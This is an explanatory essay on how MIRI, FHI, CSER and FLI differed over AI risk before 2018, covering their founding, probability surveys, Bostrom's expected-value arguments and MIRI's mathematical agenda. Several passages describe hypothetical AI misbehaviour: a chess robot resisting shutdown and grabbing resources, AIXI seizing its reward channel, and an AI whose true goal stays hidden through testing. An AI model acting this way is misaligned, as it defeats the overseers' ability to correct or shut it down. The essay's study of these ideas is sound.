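# How MIRI, FHI, CSER and FLI differed over AI risk before 2018

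## Who were the four institutes, and what problem did they share?

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI), the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) and the Future of Life Institute (FLI) were among the first organisations to study the possibility that artificial intelligence could cause a catastrophe. They were founded between 2000 and 2014 and were based in Berkeley, Oxford, Cambridge and Boston. They worried about an existential risk, meaning a risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's long-term potential. Global catastrophic risk is a wider category that includes any risk of harm on a worldwide scale, whether or not humanity could recover. The institutes agreed on the outline of the danger from AI, but they disagreed about how likely it was and what work would reduce it. They also tried to persuade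 different people.

### The argument they had in common

The reasoning is older than any of the institutes. Its first step came from I. J. Good, a mathematician who had been a codebreaker at Bletchley Park. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, Good (1965) supposed a machine that could far surpass every intellectual activity of any human being. Since designing machines is one of those activities, it could design a better machine, which could design a better one again, and this "intelligence explosion" would leave human intellect far behind. Good was in favour of this, and his paper opens with the claim that "the survival of man depends on the early construction of an ultraintelligent machine". But he wrote that people would never need to invent anything else only if the machine was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". Burden et al. (2023) reprint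 this passage in their history of the field, *From Turing's Speculations to an Academic Discipline*.

Good's step is a conjecture. If each improvement were harder to find than the last, the process might slow down well short of an explosion. Burden et al. describe the ideas of this early period as pure speculation, with neither a formal framework nor observations behind them. If Good was right about the explosion, though, it still matters a great deal whether his condition would hold.

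Nick Bostrom, the philosopher who founded FHI, argued against the hope that a superintelligence would arrive at good goals simply because it was so capable. He used the word for an intellect much smarter than the best human minds in practically every field. *The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom, 2012) put forward the orthogonality thesis, which holds that more or less any level of intelligence could in principle go together with more or less any final goal. The name comes from picturing intelligence and goals as the two axes of a graph, where a possible mind can sit almost anywhere.

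The thesis depends largely on Bostrom's definition of intelligence as skill at prediction, planning and working out means to ends. By that definition, a system can be excellent at working out how to get something without any sense of whether it is worth getting. Bostrom argues that the thesis could hold even if there are objective moral facts that move anyone who fully grasps them to act, since a system might reason perfectly about means and ends but lack whatever faculty is needed to grasp those facts. The thesis is only about what is possible, not which goals real systems will have. On that question, Bostrom makes a more practical judgement that a simple goal would be easier to build into a machine than a human-like set of values.

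The last step is the claim that even a machine with a harmless-looking goal could be dangerous. The computer scientist Steve Omohundro (2008) argued that a chess-playing robot would be dangerous unless its makers designed it very carefully, and *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence* (Omohundro 2016) cut the reasoning down to a few lines. A robot whose only goal is to play good chess can't play if it is switched off, so it has a reason to stop people from switching it off, even if nobody built in a fear of death. It also has a reason to get more resources if they would improve its chess, and to resist being given another goal, because it would then play less chess.

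Almost any goal, not just chess, would give an agent the same reasons. Bostrom named this pattern instrumental convergence. Agents with very different final goals will tend to pursue some of the same intermediate goals, because those are useful for nearly everything.

If the robot became as capable as Good's machine, it could still have no goal but chess, according to the orthogonality thesis. Instrumental convergence would give it reasons to acquire resources on a very large scale and to remove threats to itself. Humans are a threat because they can reach the off switch, and they are also made of matter it could use. The outcome could be fatal for people even though the robot never bore them any ill will.

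Several things could weaken this argument. Bostrom notes that a system has a much less clear reason to grab resources if it lacks the technology to use them easily, or if it faces rivals of similar power. Omohundro allows for odd exceptions, such as a machine whose goal is to turn itself off. He also said he had seen no evidence that giving machines goals in line with human values was extremely hard, only that simple proposals tend to bring back the same behaviour in a more complicated form.

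Burden et al. identify an assumption behind the argument, that an advanced AI would be an agent that consistently acts to maximise the expected value of some goal. I expect critics to challenge this most.

Burden et al. point out that humans, the most generally intelligent creatures we know of, do not obviously pursue goals single-mindedly. People are inconsistent and emotional, yet still intelligent. Whether a superintelligence would be more single-minded is an open question. If it were not, its having a goal would be a much weaker reason to expect it to resist being switched off.

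### The institutes

MIRI, the oldest of the four, was called the Singularity Institute until 2013. Eliezer Yudkowsky founded it with Brian and Sabine Atkins on 27 July 2000, according to Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of AI safety*. By MIRI's own account, its original goal was to speed up progress towards AI smarter than humans. Sometime between 2000 and 2003, Yudkowsky came to think that getting such a machine to share humane values would be a problem, and the institute turned most of its research to what the field now calls alignment, the technical problem of making an AI system act on the goals or values intended for it.

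Other evidence makes the turn look more gradual. According to Timelines Wiki, the institute's tax forms still gave its purpose as "Create a Friendly, self-improving Artificial Intelligence" through 2006. ("Friendly AI" was Yudkowsky's term for an AI designed from the start to pursue humanity's good.) Burden et al. could not establish when the institute gave up trying to build advanced AI or hasten its arrival. The most likely reading seems to be that Yudkowsky first changed his mind about the danger and dropped the plan to build the machine only some years later, which would make the two accounts compatible. MIRI was never large in this period. It and FHI together spent $1.75m in 2014, according to AI Impacts' *Changes in funding in the AI safety field*, and did almost all the AI safety work then under way.

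Bostrom founded FHI at Oxford University in 2005, with money from James Martin through the university's James Martin 21st Century School, now the Oxford Martin School. The university set it up for three years. FHI's first website said it aimed to become "humanity's best effort at understanding and evaluating its own long-term prospects" (Sandberg, 2024). The institute had three salaried researchers besides the director in its early years, and around 40 staff at its peak, shortly before the pandemic. Anders Sandberg's *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024* is the fullest source on FHI's size and dates, though he worked there for most of its life and warns that his history is not unbiased.

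FHI's early work dealt largely with the ethics of human enhancement rather than AI. In 2009 Bostrom began a book on existential risk, but its chapter on AI outgrew the rest and became *Superintelligence* (2014). Sandberg dates the institute's shift towards AI to around January 2011, when it held its first conference explicitly on the subject.

CSER grew out of a conversation in a Copenhagen taxi, where the philosopher Huw Price met Jaan Tallinn, one of Skype's founding engineers. Price introduced Tallinn to Martin Rees, the astronomer and former President of the Royal Society, and in 2012 the University of Cambridge announced their proposal for a centre on technologies that might threaten the human species. It then consisted of the three founders and a growing list of advisers. The announcement named biotechnology, nanotechnology and extreme climate change alongside AI. Price compared the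 danger from AI to the danger humans pose to gorillas, which are dying out because humans control their environment, not because humans are hostile to them.

CSER's founders wanted somewhat different things. In an anniversary discussion summarised by CSER (2021), Tallinn recalled that one of them hoped for strong links to the British government, one for a centre that would raise the topic's impact in the world, and one for deep academic research. They also differed at the start in how strongly they believed in an intelligence explosion. Burden et al. recount that Rees, in *Our Final Century* (2003), had placed the best-known writers on the technological "singularity" at or beyond the edge of the visionary fringe.

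FLI was the last of the four to be founded. Its founders were the physicists Max Tegmark and Anthony Aguirre, the AI safety researcher Victoria Krakovna, the psychologist Meia Chita-Tegmark and, again, Tallinn. Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of Future of Life Institute* dates the founding to March 2014, while FLI's *Our history* gives May, the month of a launch event at MIT. FLI began as a group of volunteers coordinated by Krakovna. Its *About us* page now states the mission as steering transformative technologies towards benefiting life and away from extreme, large-scale risks, and names AI, biotechnology and nuclear technology.

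FLI's first large project was a conference in Puerto Rico in January 2015 for leading AI builders and experts in economics, law and ethics. Galef (2015), in *AI Conference*, described the goal as finding research that would help maximise the benefits of AI while avoiding its pitfalls. Later that year FLI began to award research grants.

In the years before 2018 the four compared roughly as follows.

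| Institute | Breadth of risks | Main method | Main audience |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI | AI almost alone | Mathematical research on alignment, workshops, essays | Technically minded researchers and an online community |
| FHI | Existential risks in general, with AI prominent from about 2011 | Philosophical and interdisciplinary research | Academics, and increasingly AI researchers and policymakers |
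| CSER | Extreme risks from technology, including biotechnology, climate and AI | Bringing experts together across disciplines | Scientists, universities and governments |
| FLI | AI, nuclear weapons and biotechnology | Conferences, grants, open letters, films | AI researchers and the wider public |

### Why early 2018 closes the period

In 2014 there were very few places to work on AI safety. By 2016 more than 50 organisations had programmes in the area, and total spending had reached perhaps $6.6m by AI Impacts' estimate, nearly four times the 2014 figure. According to *Changes in funding in the AI safety field*, several key researchers had moved from MIRI and FHI to Google DeepMind and OpenAI. Companies pay high salaries, so part of the rise in spending came from paying the same people more. Their departure probably mattered more than the money, since it brought the small institutes' ideas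 into the companies that were building AI.

Two university centres, the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence and the Center for Human-Compatible AI, also began work in 2016. That year the foundation Open Philanthropy made AI safety a focus area, and its grants soon changed the scale of the field. Timelines Wiki lists $30m for OpenAI in 2017, compared with $3.75m for MIRI. By Sandberg's figures, the foundation gave FHI £13.3m in 2018, about ten times what FHI's original funder had given it between 2006 and 2012. After that, the work of the four institutes is hard to separate from that of the new laboratories, centres and funders. There is also less evidence about MIRI, because it announced late in 2018 that it would keep its research private by default.

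Three of the four institutes still exist. MIRI is still a nonprofit in Berkeley, and it now argues for a halt to all AI development until someone has solved the alignment problem. The Future of Humanity Institute closed on 16 April 2024. CSER remains a research centre of the University of Cambridge, according to the article *Centre for the Study of Existential Risk* on Kris Yotam's wiki. FLI still works on policy, outreach and grant-making. It has more than 35 full-time staff in the United States and Europe, according to the note on the institute that now accompanies Galef's post.

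## How likely did each institute think an AI catastrophe was?

Before 2018, none of the four institutes seems to have published an official estimate of the probability of an AI catastrophe. The evidence, which consists of founders' books and articles, remarks by staff and a handful of surveys, points fairly clearly to MIRI as the most pessimistic of the four. But "pessimistic" can mean believing that a catastrophe is likely, that making a very capable AI safe is technically hard, or that society won't deal with the problem unless somebody pushes it to.

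Someone can hold one of these beliefs without the others. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, was very pessimistic about the technical problem but did not share MIRI's alarm. In *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute*, Karnofsky (2012) put the chance of disaster above 90% if MIRI built a superintelligence with goals it believed to be good for humanity, even if a hundred brilliant experts had checked the reasoning. But he also thought it more than 90% likely that MIRI's distinction between Friendly and unfriendly goals would turn out not to matter.

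A founder's opinion is also an unreliable guide to what an institute's staff thought. FHI printed a notice on its survey reports that the views in them were the authors' own. The economist Robin Hanson, an FHI research associate, was a prominent sceptic about a sudden intelligence explosion. MIRI published his book-length argument with Yudkowsky on the subject, *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013).

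### What the founders and their colleagues wrote

Yudkowsky's best-known early statement is a chapter in *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008), which Bostrom co-edited. Yudkowsky (2006) began the draft by warning that the greatest danger of AI is that people conclude too early that they understand it. He also criticised what he called the Giant Cheesecake Fallacy, which is assuming that a powerful intelligence will do something just because it could. A superintelligence could bake enormous cheesecakes, for example, but that is no reason to expect a future full of them. The chapter does not forecast doom, and this argument counts against confident predictions of catastrophe as well as of utopia.

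In 2012, MIRI's staff were still fairly cautious in print. In an overview of their case, they claimed a "substantial chance" of human-level AI before 2100 and a "good chance" that an intelligence explosion would follow. They wrote that an uncontrolled explosion could destroy everything people value, while a controlled one would bring enormous benefits.

The most direct comparison with FHI comes from an FHI researcher who answered questions online while MIRI still had its old name. This researcher was about as worried as MIRI's staff, and more worried than most of FHI. Colleagues at FHI had given each of several steps a probability between 20% and 80%, including that human-level AI is possible this century, that it would lead to an intelligence explosion, and that the explosion would lead to doom. Multiplied together, these gave roughly 10–20%. The researcher recalled the figures from memory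 and could not find the originals, so they are only a rough guide.

The same account implies that MIRI's people thought the last two steps were close to inevitable. If so, the institutes could have agreed about when AI would arrive and still disagreed greatly about the danger. Someone who gives human-level AI a 55% chance this century and treats the other two steps as certain would put the chance of catastrophe at 55%, not 17%.

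The researcher also thought the difference might come from how each person had arrived at FHI. AI had drawn the researcher there, while the colleagues had come through other interests, and a person's starting point may anchor their estimates. The researcher therefore concluded that AI was probably less risky than it felt.

In a chapter of *Superintelligence* (2014) titled "Is the default outcome doom?", Bostrom argued that existential catastrophe is a plausible default outcome of creating a superintelligence. The default is what happens if nobody manages to prevent it, so someone could agree with Bostrom and still think catastrophe fairly unlikely overall, if they expected prevention to succeed. In 2020 the philosopher Toby Ord, who worked at FHI, put the chance of existential catastrophe from unaligned AI at about 10% over the next hundred years, which is in line with the researcher's recollection.

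The views of CSER's founders, Rees, Tallinn and Price, are hard to combine into a single position. In his 2003 book, Rees put the chance of civilisation ending this century as high as 50:50, according to Whitehead's *Cambridge University study centre focuses on risks that could annihilate mankind*. That estimate covered all dangers, not just AI, and the end of civilisation need not mean extinction. Tallinn was much more worried about AI in particular. Price recalled in a 2013 newspaper essay that Tallinn had told him that, in his more pessimistic moments, he felt more likely to die in an AI accident than of cancer or heart disease. Price himself thought it reasonable to predict that intelligence would escape the limits of biology in this century or the next.

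Tallinn also co-founded FLI, but its public statements sound more like Tegmark. In a 2014 article, Tegmark, Stephen Hawking, Stuart Russell and Frank Wilczek wrote that success in creating AI would be the biggest event in human history, and might be the last "unless we learn how to avoid the risks". *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) quotes the article when introducing its survey. Tegmark's book *Life 3.0* (2017) describes a dozen futures that might follow superintelligence, including utopias and the end of humanity, and asks readers which they would prefer. *MIRI* (2015), an article on FLI's website, said that experts thought the threat more banal than in science fiction but just as real. These statements all treat catastrophe as a serious possibility but give no odds.

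The institutes seem to have differed less over how hard the technical problem was. Karnofsky summarized MIRI's view as being that an AI will have harmful goals unless its designers take great care, because the things humans value are a tiny part of what an AI could value. Yudkowsky distinguished between choosing a bad goal for the AI and choosing a good one but wrongly assuming that a system that pursues it in one setting will also pursue it in another. Bostrom called the challenge quite possibly the most daunting that humanity has ever faced. The FHI researcher doubted that anyone could build a Friendly AI in time and wanted to look for alternatives. One reader asked in reply who at MIRI thought otherwise.

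CSER's and FLI's founders took less definite positions on how likely a catastrophe was. FLI's grants to AI researchers suggest that its founders thought ordinary research would solve the problem, though they may not have thought it would be easy.

All four institutes presumably thought society wouldn't deal with the danger unprompted, or they would have had little reason to exist. They disagreed about how much prompting would help. In Open Philanthropy's *conversation about MIRI strategy* (2013), Yudkowsky explained that he had never had much hope of handing safety results to an AI project that was about to destroy the world. He thought a project would need to have taken safety seriously from the beginning, at a level far beyond anything he saw in the field. Bostrom compared humanity to children playing with a bomb, with no adult in sight. CSER and FLI were bets that scientists, governments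 and AI researchers would respond if respectable people raised the subject.

Karnofsky's later experience partly supports both sides. In Open Philanthropy's *Some Key Ways in Which I've Changed My Mind*, he wrote that he had once assumed AI experts ignored MIRI because they had strong counterarguments. After he moved to San Francisco in 2013 and met people in the field, he found that most were uninterested, or afraid of seeming unserious, and had no particular reason for dismissing the risk. So they had not addressed the risk without prompting. But many people took *Superintelligence* seriously when it came out, which surprised him because he thought its message was very similar to what MIRI had been saying without much success.

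MIRI became much more pessimistic afterwards. On 1 April 2022 Yudkowsky announced, ostensibly as a joke, that its new strategy was "death with dignity". *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions* (Kraus, 2025) quotes his explanation that "humanity isn't going to solve the alignment problem, or even try very hard", which is pessimistic about both the technical problem and society. I would be wary of attributing the same view to MIRI in 2008, though Yudkowsky's thinking had already changed a lot by then. In *The Magnitude of His Own Folly*, from September 2008, he recalled having once believed that a superintelligence would be too smart to be corrupted.

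### The surveys

FHI ran an early survey at a conference on global catastrophic risks in Oxford in July 2008. Sandberg and Bostrom asked participants for their best guess at the chance of various disasters before 2100 (*Global Catastrophic Risks Survey*, 2008). The median estimate for human extinction caused by superintelligent AI was 5%, the same as for nanotechnology weapons and higher than for all wars combined (4%), engineered pandemics (2%) and nuclear war (1%). The median for extinction from any cause was 19%.

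The median estimate of the chance that AI would kill at least a billion people was 5%, the same as for extinction. For nuclear war, the median fell from 10% for a billion deaths to 1% for extinction. Participants seem to have thought that an AI capable of killing a billion people would probably kill everyone, as one would expect from instrumental convergence.

Sandberg and Bostrom do not report how many people replied. They also left out blank answers, although they note that some of the blanks may have meant zero. If so, the true medians would be lower.

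Sandberg and Bostrom ran another poll at FHI's conference on machine intelligence in January 2011 and got 35 replies, a response rate of about 41%. Respondents put more weight on extremely good and extremely bad outcomes than on anything in between. Many individuals gave a lot of weight to both extremes, so the pattern was not just a disagreement between optimists and pessimists. In *Machine Intelligence Survey* (2011), Sandberg and Bostrom warned that they had polled an "already self-selected group" and that the results deserved "a large grain of salt".

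In 2012 and 2013, Müller and Bostrom surveyed 549 people, including many well outside FHI, and 170 replied. The respondents came from four groups, one of which had attended conferences on artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with the broad abilities of a human. Müller and Bostrom asked them to assume that a machine will at some point be able to do most human jobs at least as well as a typical person. They then had to divide 100% between five possible long-run effects on humanity, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (existential catastrophe)".

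| Group | Replies | Mean for "extremely good" | Mean for "existential catastrophe" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conference on the philosophy and theory of AI | 43 of 88 | 17% | 18% |
| AGI conferences in Oxford | 72 of 111 | 28% | 24% |
| Greek association of AI researchers | 26 of 250 | 31% | 6% |
| 100 most-cited AI authors | 29 of 100 | 20% | 8% |
| All | 170 of 549 | 24% | 18% |

The overall figure is as high as 18% largely because participants in the AGI conferences supplied the most replies and gave the highest estimate. If each group counted equally, the average would be 14%. The two groups of mainly technical researchers gave estimates less than half as high as the overall figure.

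People who thought the question was confused may also have been less likely to answer. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, a long-standing critic of AI, refused and called the questionnaire biased. Müller and Bostrom pressed 28 people who had not replied and got three more responses. That was too few to show whether such critics were underrepresented, and they used these responses only to check predictions about when such machines would arrive.

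None of these surveys sorted answers by institute. In May 2021 Rob Bensinger, who worked at MIRI, ran one that partly did. He approached about 117 people who worked on long-term AI risk at MIRI, FHI, OpenAI, DeepMind, the Center for Human-Compatible AI and Open Philanthropy, or who had recently left OpenAI, and 44 replied. He asked how likely it was that the overall value of the future would be "drastically less than it could have been" for each of two reasons. The median answer was 20% for humanity not having done enough technical AI safety research, and 30% for AI systems not having done what the people deploying them wanted.

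Only five respondents gave MIRI as their affiliation. Their answers to the second question had a mean of 80% and a median of 70%. The mean for respondents who named another organisation, including FHI, was about 28%.

*Survey on AI existential risk scenarios*, from the same year, also went to CSER and FLI staff. Its 75 respondents gave a median chance of 10% and a mean of 23% for an existential catastrophe due to AI. The median was a third of Bensinger's, which is strange because the question covered deliberate misuse of AI as well as systems that fail to do what people want, so the figures should have been higher than his.

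Some of the gap probably came from who replied, because only one respondent to the second survey named MIRI. The form may also have mattered, since it offered fourteen options below 10% and only two above 90%, which could have made low answers seem more normal. Bensinger's wording was also vague. He would have counted the loss of a tenth of humanity's potential as drastic, whereas Ord reserved "existential catastrophe" for the loss of most of that potential.

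If changes of this kind can move a median by a factor of three, surveys of a few dozen volunteers cannot establish how likely a catastrophe is. They are more useful for finding large differences between groups. MIRI's sample of five people is very small, but its gap from the other groups is large and fits the FHI researcher's account from years earlier. I think MIRI was probably more pessimistic than FHI throughout the 2010s, though this evidence doesn't show by how much.

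Researchers outside these circles have given lower figures. In a survey released in 2017, people who had published at two leading machine learning conferences gave a median probability of 5% to an extremely bad long-run outcome such as extinction. AI Impacts polled 2,778 published AI researchers in late 2023, and their median for extinction or similarly severe disempowerment was still 5%. Depending on the wording, between 38% and 51% of them gave at least a 10% chance to outcomes as bad as extinction. These answers predate the much more capable systems of the last three years.

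Some leading researchers now describe the danger in terms that would have been unusual before 2018. *AI Experts on Catastrophe Scenarios*, on the companion site to Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, quotes Ilya Sutskever of OpenAI writing in 2023 that superintelligence could lead to human extinction. The statements collected there are not a representative sample, and Yudkowsky and Soares had an obvious motive to collect them.

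### Bostrom's case for priority

Probability mattered because the institutes wanted money and talent that could have gone to other good causes. People usually compare causes by expected value, which is the benefit of success multiplied by the chance that the work brings it about.

Bostrom (2013), in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*, supposed that Earth stays habitable for another billion years and supports a billion people at any one time. That gives 10⁹ × 10⁹ = 10¹⁸ years of human life, or 10¹⁶ lives of a hundred years each. Lowering existential risk by a millionth of a percentage point, a probability of 10⁻⁸, would then save an expected 10⁻⁸ × 10¹⁶ = 10⁸ lives, or a hundred million. Bostrom considered this estimate cautious because it leaves out people living beyond Earth and minds running on computers.

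Bostrom had made a related argument about speed in 2003. Galaxies last for billions of years, so delaying their settlement by a few decades loses a negligible share of what the future could hold. He estimated that cutting existential risk by a single percentage point would justify a delay of over 10 million years. This is a strong argument against hurrying towards superintelligence, as Yudkowsky wanted to do in 2000. Bostrom summed up the practical advice as "maxipok", which means maximising the probability of an OK outcome, one without an existential catastrophe.

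The calculation counts a life that might exist in a million years as equal to the life of someone alive now, which many people would reject. Also, if lowering the risk by 10⁻⁸ saves a hundred million lives in expectation, then raising it by the same amount loses as many lives. Nobody can measure effects this small, so somebody who relied on the calculation alone could not tell whether a project was doing immense good or immense harm. They would need a separate reason to think that the project helps.

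The tiny number in Bostrom's calculation is the reduction in risk, not the risk itself. He wrote that people who had studied the question typically put total existential risk this century at 10–20%. As evidence he cited the 19% figure from FHI's own 2008 poll, but warned that the respondents might not be representative.

Counting the 10¹⁶ future lives mainly sets extinction apart from lesser disasters. If only people alive today count, a catastrophe that kills 99% of humanity is nearly as bad as one that kills everybody, but on Bostrom's view it is far less bad if the survivors can recover.

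### The dispute over tiny probabilities

Some of MIRI's supporters made a cruder argument, telling Karnofsky that even if MIRI's arguments were weak and its staff unimpressive, its goal was so important that donations would be worthwhile at a tiny probability of success. He rejected this as a form of "Pascal's mugging", named after a story in which a stranger demands money and threatens to use magical powers to kill an unimaginable number of people if he doesn't get it. The threat is almost certainly false, but the stranger can always name a bigger number. If the victim simply multiplies probabilities by stakes, some number will be big enough to make paying look sensible.

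Karnofsky had explained his objection in earlier posts. He thought a rough estimate of how much good a charity does should be adjusted towards one's prior expectation, and that rougher estimates should be adjusted more. Suppose someone expects a charity's value to be around 0 in some unit, with a standard deviation of 1, and then sees an estimate of 10 with a standard error of 10. If both uncertainties follow a bell curve, the best combined estimate is 10 × 1/(1 + 10²), or about 0.1. For an estimate of 1,000 with a standard error of 1,000, the same formula gives about 0.001, so a larger claim can count for less if it is also less certain.

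This depends a good deal on the bell curve, which treats enormous differences in value between charities as practically impossible. Anyone who accepted Bostrom's calculation would think such differences were real and would start from other assumptions. But Karnofsky's formula shows why a very large number alone is a poor reason to donate.

Karnofsky reported that Yudkowsky and Michael Vassar, another prominent figure at MIRI, also thought the argument invalid and believed that people should support MIRI only if they found its case strong. He later wrote for Open Philanthropy that the term "Pascal's mugging" had come from MIRI, which had consistently opposed such arguments. For some time he had thought his main disagreement with MIRI's supporters was over these arguments, although he did not disagree with MIRI about them.

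I think MIRI could agree without weakening its case largely because its estimates were so high. As an invented example, suppose AI has a 50% chance of killing everyone, all the safety work in the world has a one in ten chance of preventing this, and a donor pays for a ten-thousandth of that work. If each part of the work contributes equally, the donor lowers the risk by 0.5 × 0.1 × 0.0001, or five in a million. With seven billion people alive, this saves 35,000 lives in expectation, not counting future people. Replacing the 50% with FHI's rougher 15% still gives about 10,000. With numbers like these, neither institute needed to count 10¹⁶ future lives to argue that the work was worth funding.

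Five in a million is a small probability, but a voter's chance of deciding an election is also minute, and that doesn't make elections a trick. The voter's chance is small because many people share the work. The mugging is different because the mugger's whole story is incredible.

The one-in-ten figure is the weak point of the argument. A high probability of catastrophe makes a solution more valuable, but it isn't evidence that a particular institute can find one. If the technical problem is as hard as MIRI thought, its chance of success might be very low, and the expected-value argument would again have to depend on enormous stakes. Karnofsky thought in 2012 that MIRI's work would most likely have no effect, and that any effect it did have would make things worse.

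He changed his mind about AI risk over the next three years, and by 2016 he was calling it an outstanding opportunity for philanthropy. He attributed this to the reception of *Superintelligence*, what he learned at FLI's Puerto Rico conference and from machine learning itself, and a growing respect for the people who had raised the issue. He had come to think the risk was real, a judgement about probability that does not depend on how many people might live in the next billion years.

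## Why did MIRI work almost only on mathematics?

MIRI's pessimism explains why it thought the problem was urgent, but not why it spent five years on questions in mathematical logic. Before 2013 it mostly ran an annual conference, wrote strategy papers and built an online community around Yudkowsky's essays on how to reason well. At the beginning of 2013 it turned to technical research, which, according to MIRI's own history, focused on foundational mathematics until 2018.

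The fullest record of MIRI's reasons is a 62-page transcript of a conversation on 27 October 2013 (MIRI 2014). Yudkowsky and Luke Muehlhauser, then MIRI's executive director, met three people who doubted its strategy. They were Karnofsky; Jacob Steinhardt, a graduate student in computer science at Stanford; and Dario Amodei, a Stanford biophysicist who now runs the AI company Anthropic. MIRI edited and paraphrased the transcript, so its wording may not be exactly what people said.

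### Two sets of reasons

Yudkowsky believed that society was not dealing with AI risk and probably never would, so he wanted MIRI to gather people who could work through the theoretical problems blocking a safe superintelligence, and to raise the money to pay them.

Yudkowsky wanted safety built in from the start because he thought it much easier to fit loosely designed parts into a safe system than to make a loosely designed system safe afterwards. A safe AI could include a statistically trained vision system, because that part would only supply beliefs about the world. It could even include a program that found proofs by a method nobody understood, provided that another program checked the proofs. But if somebody had already assembled a powerful AI out of such parts, he doubted that anyone could add a safe overall structure. He worried most about the part that would rewrite the system itself,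 because one mistake there could permanently change the system's goals.

Steinhardt thought that the more technical safety research people had done, the later in a project they could add safety measures. Building safety in from the start needs the least research, but somebody has to persuade the developers to do it, unless MIRI or a group close to it builds the AI itself.

Karnofsky thought the problem was far too big for a small team that Yudkowsky had trained. He wanted work on it to become an academic field like string theory. Muehlhauser said it was quite reasonable to doubt that a nonprofit could build a safe AI before the rest of the world built an unsafe one. Yudkowsky had trouble with Karnofsky's plan because building a Friendly AI and building an unfriendly one would require mostly the same knowledge. He couldn't picture a world in which everyone knew how to build a Friendly AI but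 nobody had known how to build an unfriendly one five years earlier.

Muehlhauser was less sure than Yudkowsky how AI would develop, and he gave more varied reasons. He agreed that nobody else would do the technical work. He also thought the only way to answer some strategic questions, such as how narrow a target a Friendly AI would be, was to try to design one. In his view, technical problems attracted cleverer people than strategy did, and he could then get those people to think about strategy as well. For example, he was starting a reading group on the draft of Bostrom's *Superintelligence* and had invited people from MIRI's mathematical workshops. He thought academics took more notice of technical results too. FHI and other groups had also taken over much of the strategy research and community-building that MIRI used to do.

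Most of these reasons would still be good ones if Yudkowsky were wrong about how AI would develop, but they support technical research in general, not mathematical logic specifically. The case for mathematics depended on his view of testing. Steinhardt questioned whether mathematicians had the best skills for the job, and Karnofsky wanted MIRI to spend more time with people who worked on AI.

### Why testing would not be enough

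Suppose that someone draws 1,000 balls from a well-mixed barrel and none of them is black. If the next ball comes from the same barrel, Laplace's rule of succession puts the chance that it is black at 1/1,002, or just under one in a thousand. Yudkowsky trusted guarantees like this, but he did not think that testing a superintelligence and then letting it act in the world would be like drawing from the same barrel. He called this the problem of context change.

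In his example, programmers build an AI whose goal, unknown to them, is to produce smiles. While the AI is weak, it can only get smiles by making people happy, and 10,000 tests in a row go well. Then it becomes powerful enough to cover the universe with smiling faces directly, so it no longer needs to make people happy. The programmers had misunderstood its goal from the start, and they couldn't have discovered this by testing the AI while it was weak.

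Steinhardt and Amodei found this implausible. An AI needs a detailed understanding of people to make them smile, and both researchers thought it would be odd for an AI with that understanding to have such a crude goal. Steinhardt added that the world changes constantly, so a system that couldn't cope with change would stop working long before it became dangerous.

Yudkowsky replied that he was worried about an AI's values, not its beliefs. He argued that "reality bites back" against mistaken beliefs, because they lead to failed predictions that the healthy parts of the system can detect. But if something corrupts a tenth of the AI's goals, no failed prediction will reveal the error. This seems a good answer to Steinhardt's point about robustness, which was mostly about competence, though it shows only that an AI could have a crude goal and still perform well, not that crude goals are likely.

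Yudkowsky worried more because he expected a powerful AI to rewrite itself many times. Suppose, for illustration, that each rewrite has an independent 1% chance of damaging the AI's goals. The chance that the goals survive 100 rewrites is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. After 1,000 rewrites, it is roughly one in 23,000. Testing that gets each rewrite 99% right is therefore not nearly good enough. Yudkowsky wanted the AI to have something like a proof that its goals would survive each change, so that errors would not accumulate.

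He wanted to prove theorems about the AI's own reasoning, not about the outside world, for which he thought formal logic was a terrible fit. The AI's reasoning could still deal in probabilities. He pointed out that engineers prove more and more about a computer chip's transistors without having to prove anything about the chip's surroundings.

### The agent foundations agenda

The resulting research became known as agent foundations, the mathematics of how idealised agents reason, make decisions and modify themselves. The agents are idealised partly because they often have unlimited computing power, which no real machine has. Yudkowsky defended this approach by arguing that people who couldn't say what a safe agent would look like even with unlimited computing power didn't yet understand the problem, and that human supervision and clever patches wouldn't make up for this.

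AIXI, a formal definition of an ideal agent by the computer scientist Marcus Hutter, shows what he had in mind. AIXI has infinite computing power and chooses the actions it predicts will bring the most reward. In *Reply to Holden on 'Tool AI'*, Yudkowsky argued that a close reading of the equations shows that AIXI would try to seize control of the channel that delivers its rewards. The equations also place the agent outside the world it acts on, so it might drop an anvil on its own head without expecting any harm. Yudkowsky thought people needed to spot such flaws on paper, before anyone built the machine.

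Much of MIRI's early effort went into the problem of self-trust. An AI that acts only after proving an action safe might consider building a more capable successor that follows the same rule. To approve the successor, it has to show that whatever the successor proves safe really is safe. If both use the same proof system, the AI has to show that its own system never proves anything false.

Löb's theorem, a result in logic from 1955, makes it difficult for an AI to approve a successor that uses the same system of proof. If such a system can prove the sentence "if this system can prove P, then P is true", then it can also prove P. A system that could prove this sentence for every P could therefore prove everything, including falsehoods. The AI could safely approve a successor with a weaker system of proof, but then each generation would be able to prove less than the last. MIRI called this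 problem the Löbian obstacle.

MIRI worked on the Löbian obstacle, which Yudkowsky valued because it was "crisp and mathy", a precise statement of something nobody knew how to do, so other people could start work on it. Steinhardt had assumed that MIRI worked on it because nobody could build a safe AI without overcoming it, but Yudkowsky told him that it might have a simple solution or might never come up in a real AI. Steinhardt said he had heard Yudkowsky deny several times that it was a huge obstacle, but had always taken him to mean that it was a minor one.

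According to MIRI's (2014) summary of disagreements, published with the transcript, Yudkowsky thought that MIRI had to get a problem 50% or 80% of the way to a solution before handing it to outsiders. Steinhardt and Amodei thought a clear description in English would be enough, since academics are trained to turn such descriptions into formal problems. If Yudkowsky was right about academics, it made sense to begin with the Löbian obstacle. But choosing problems for their neatness is risky, because the neatest problems may not be the ones that matter.

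Another part of the agenda dealt with logical uncertainty. Ordinary probability theory assumes that a reasoner already knows every logical consequence of what it knows, which no real reasoner does. The quadrillionth digit of pi is fixed, but someone who hasn't computed it can sensibly give each possible digit a 10% chance. An AI that reasons about its own code, or about a successor's, will often be in this position.

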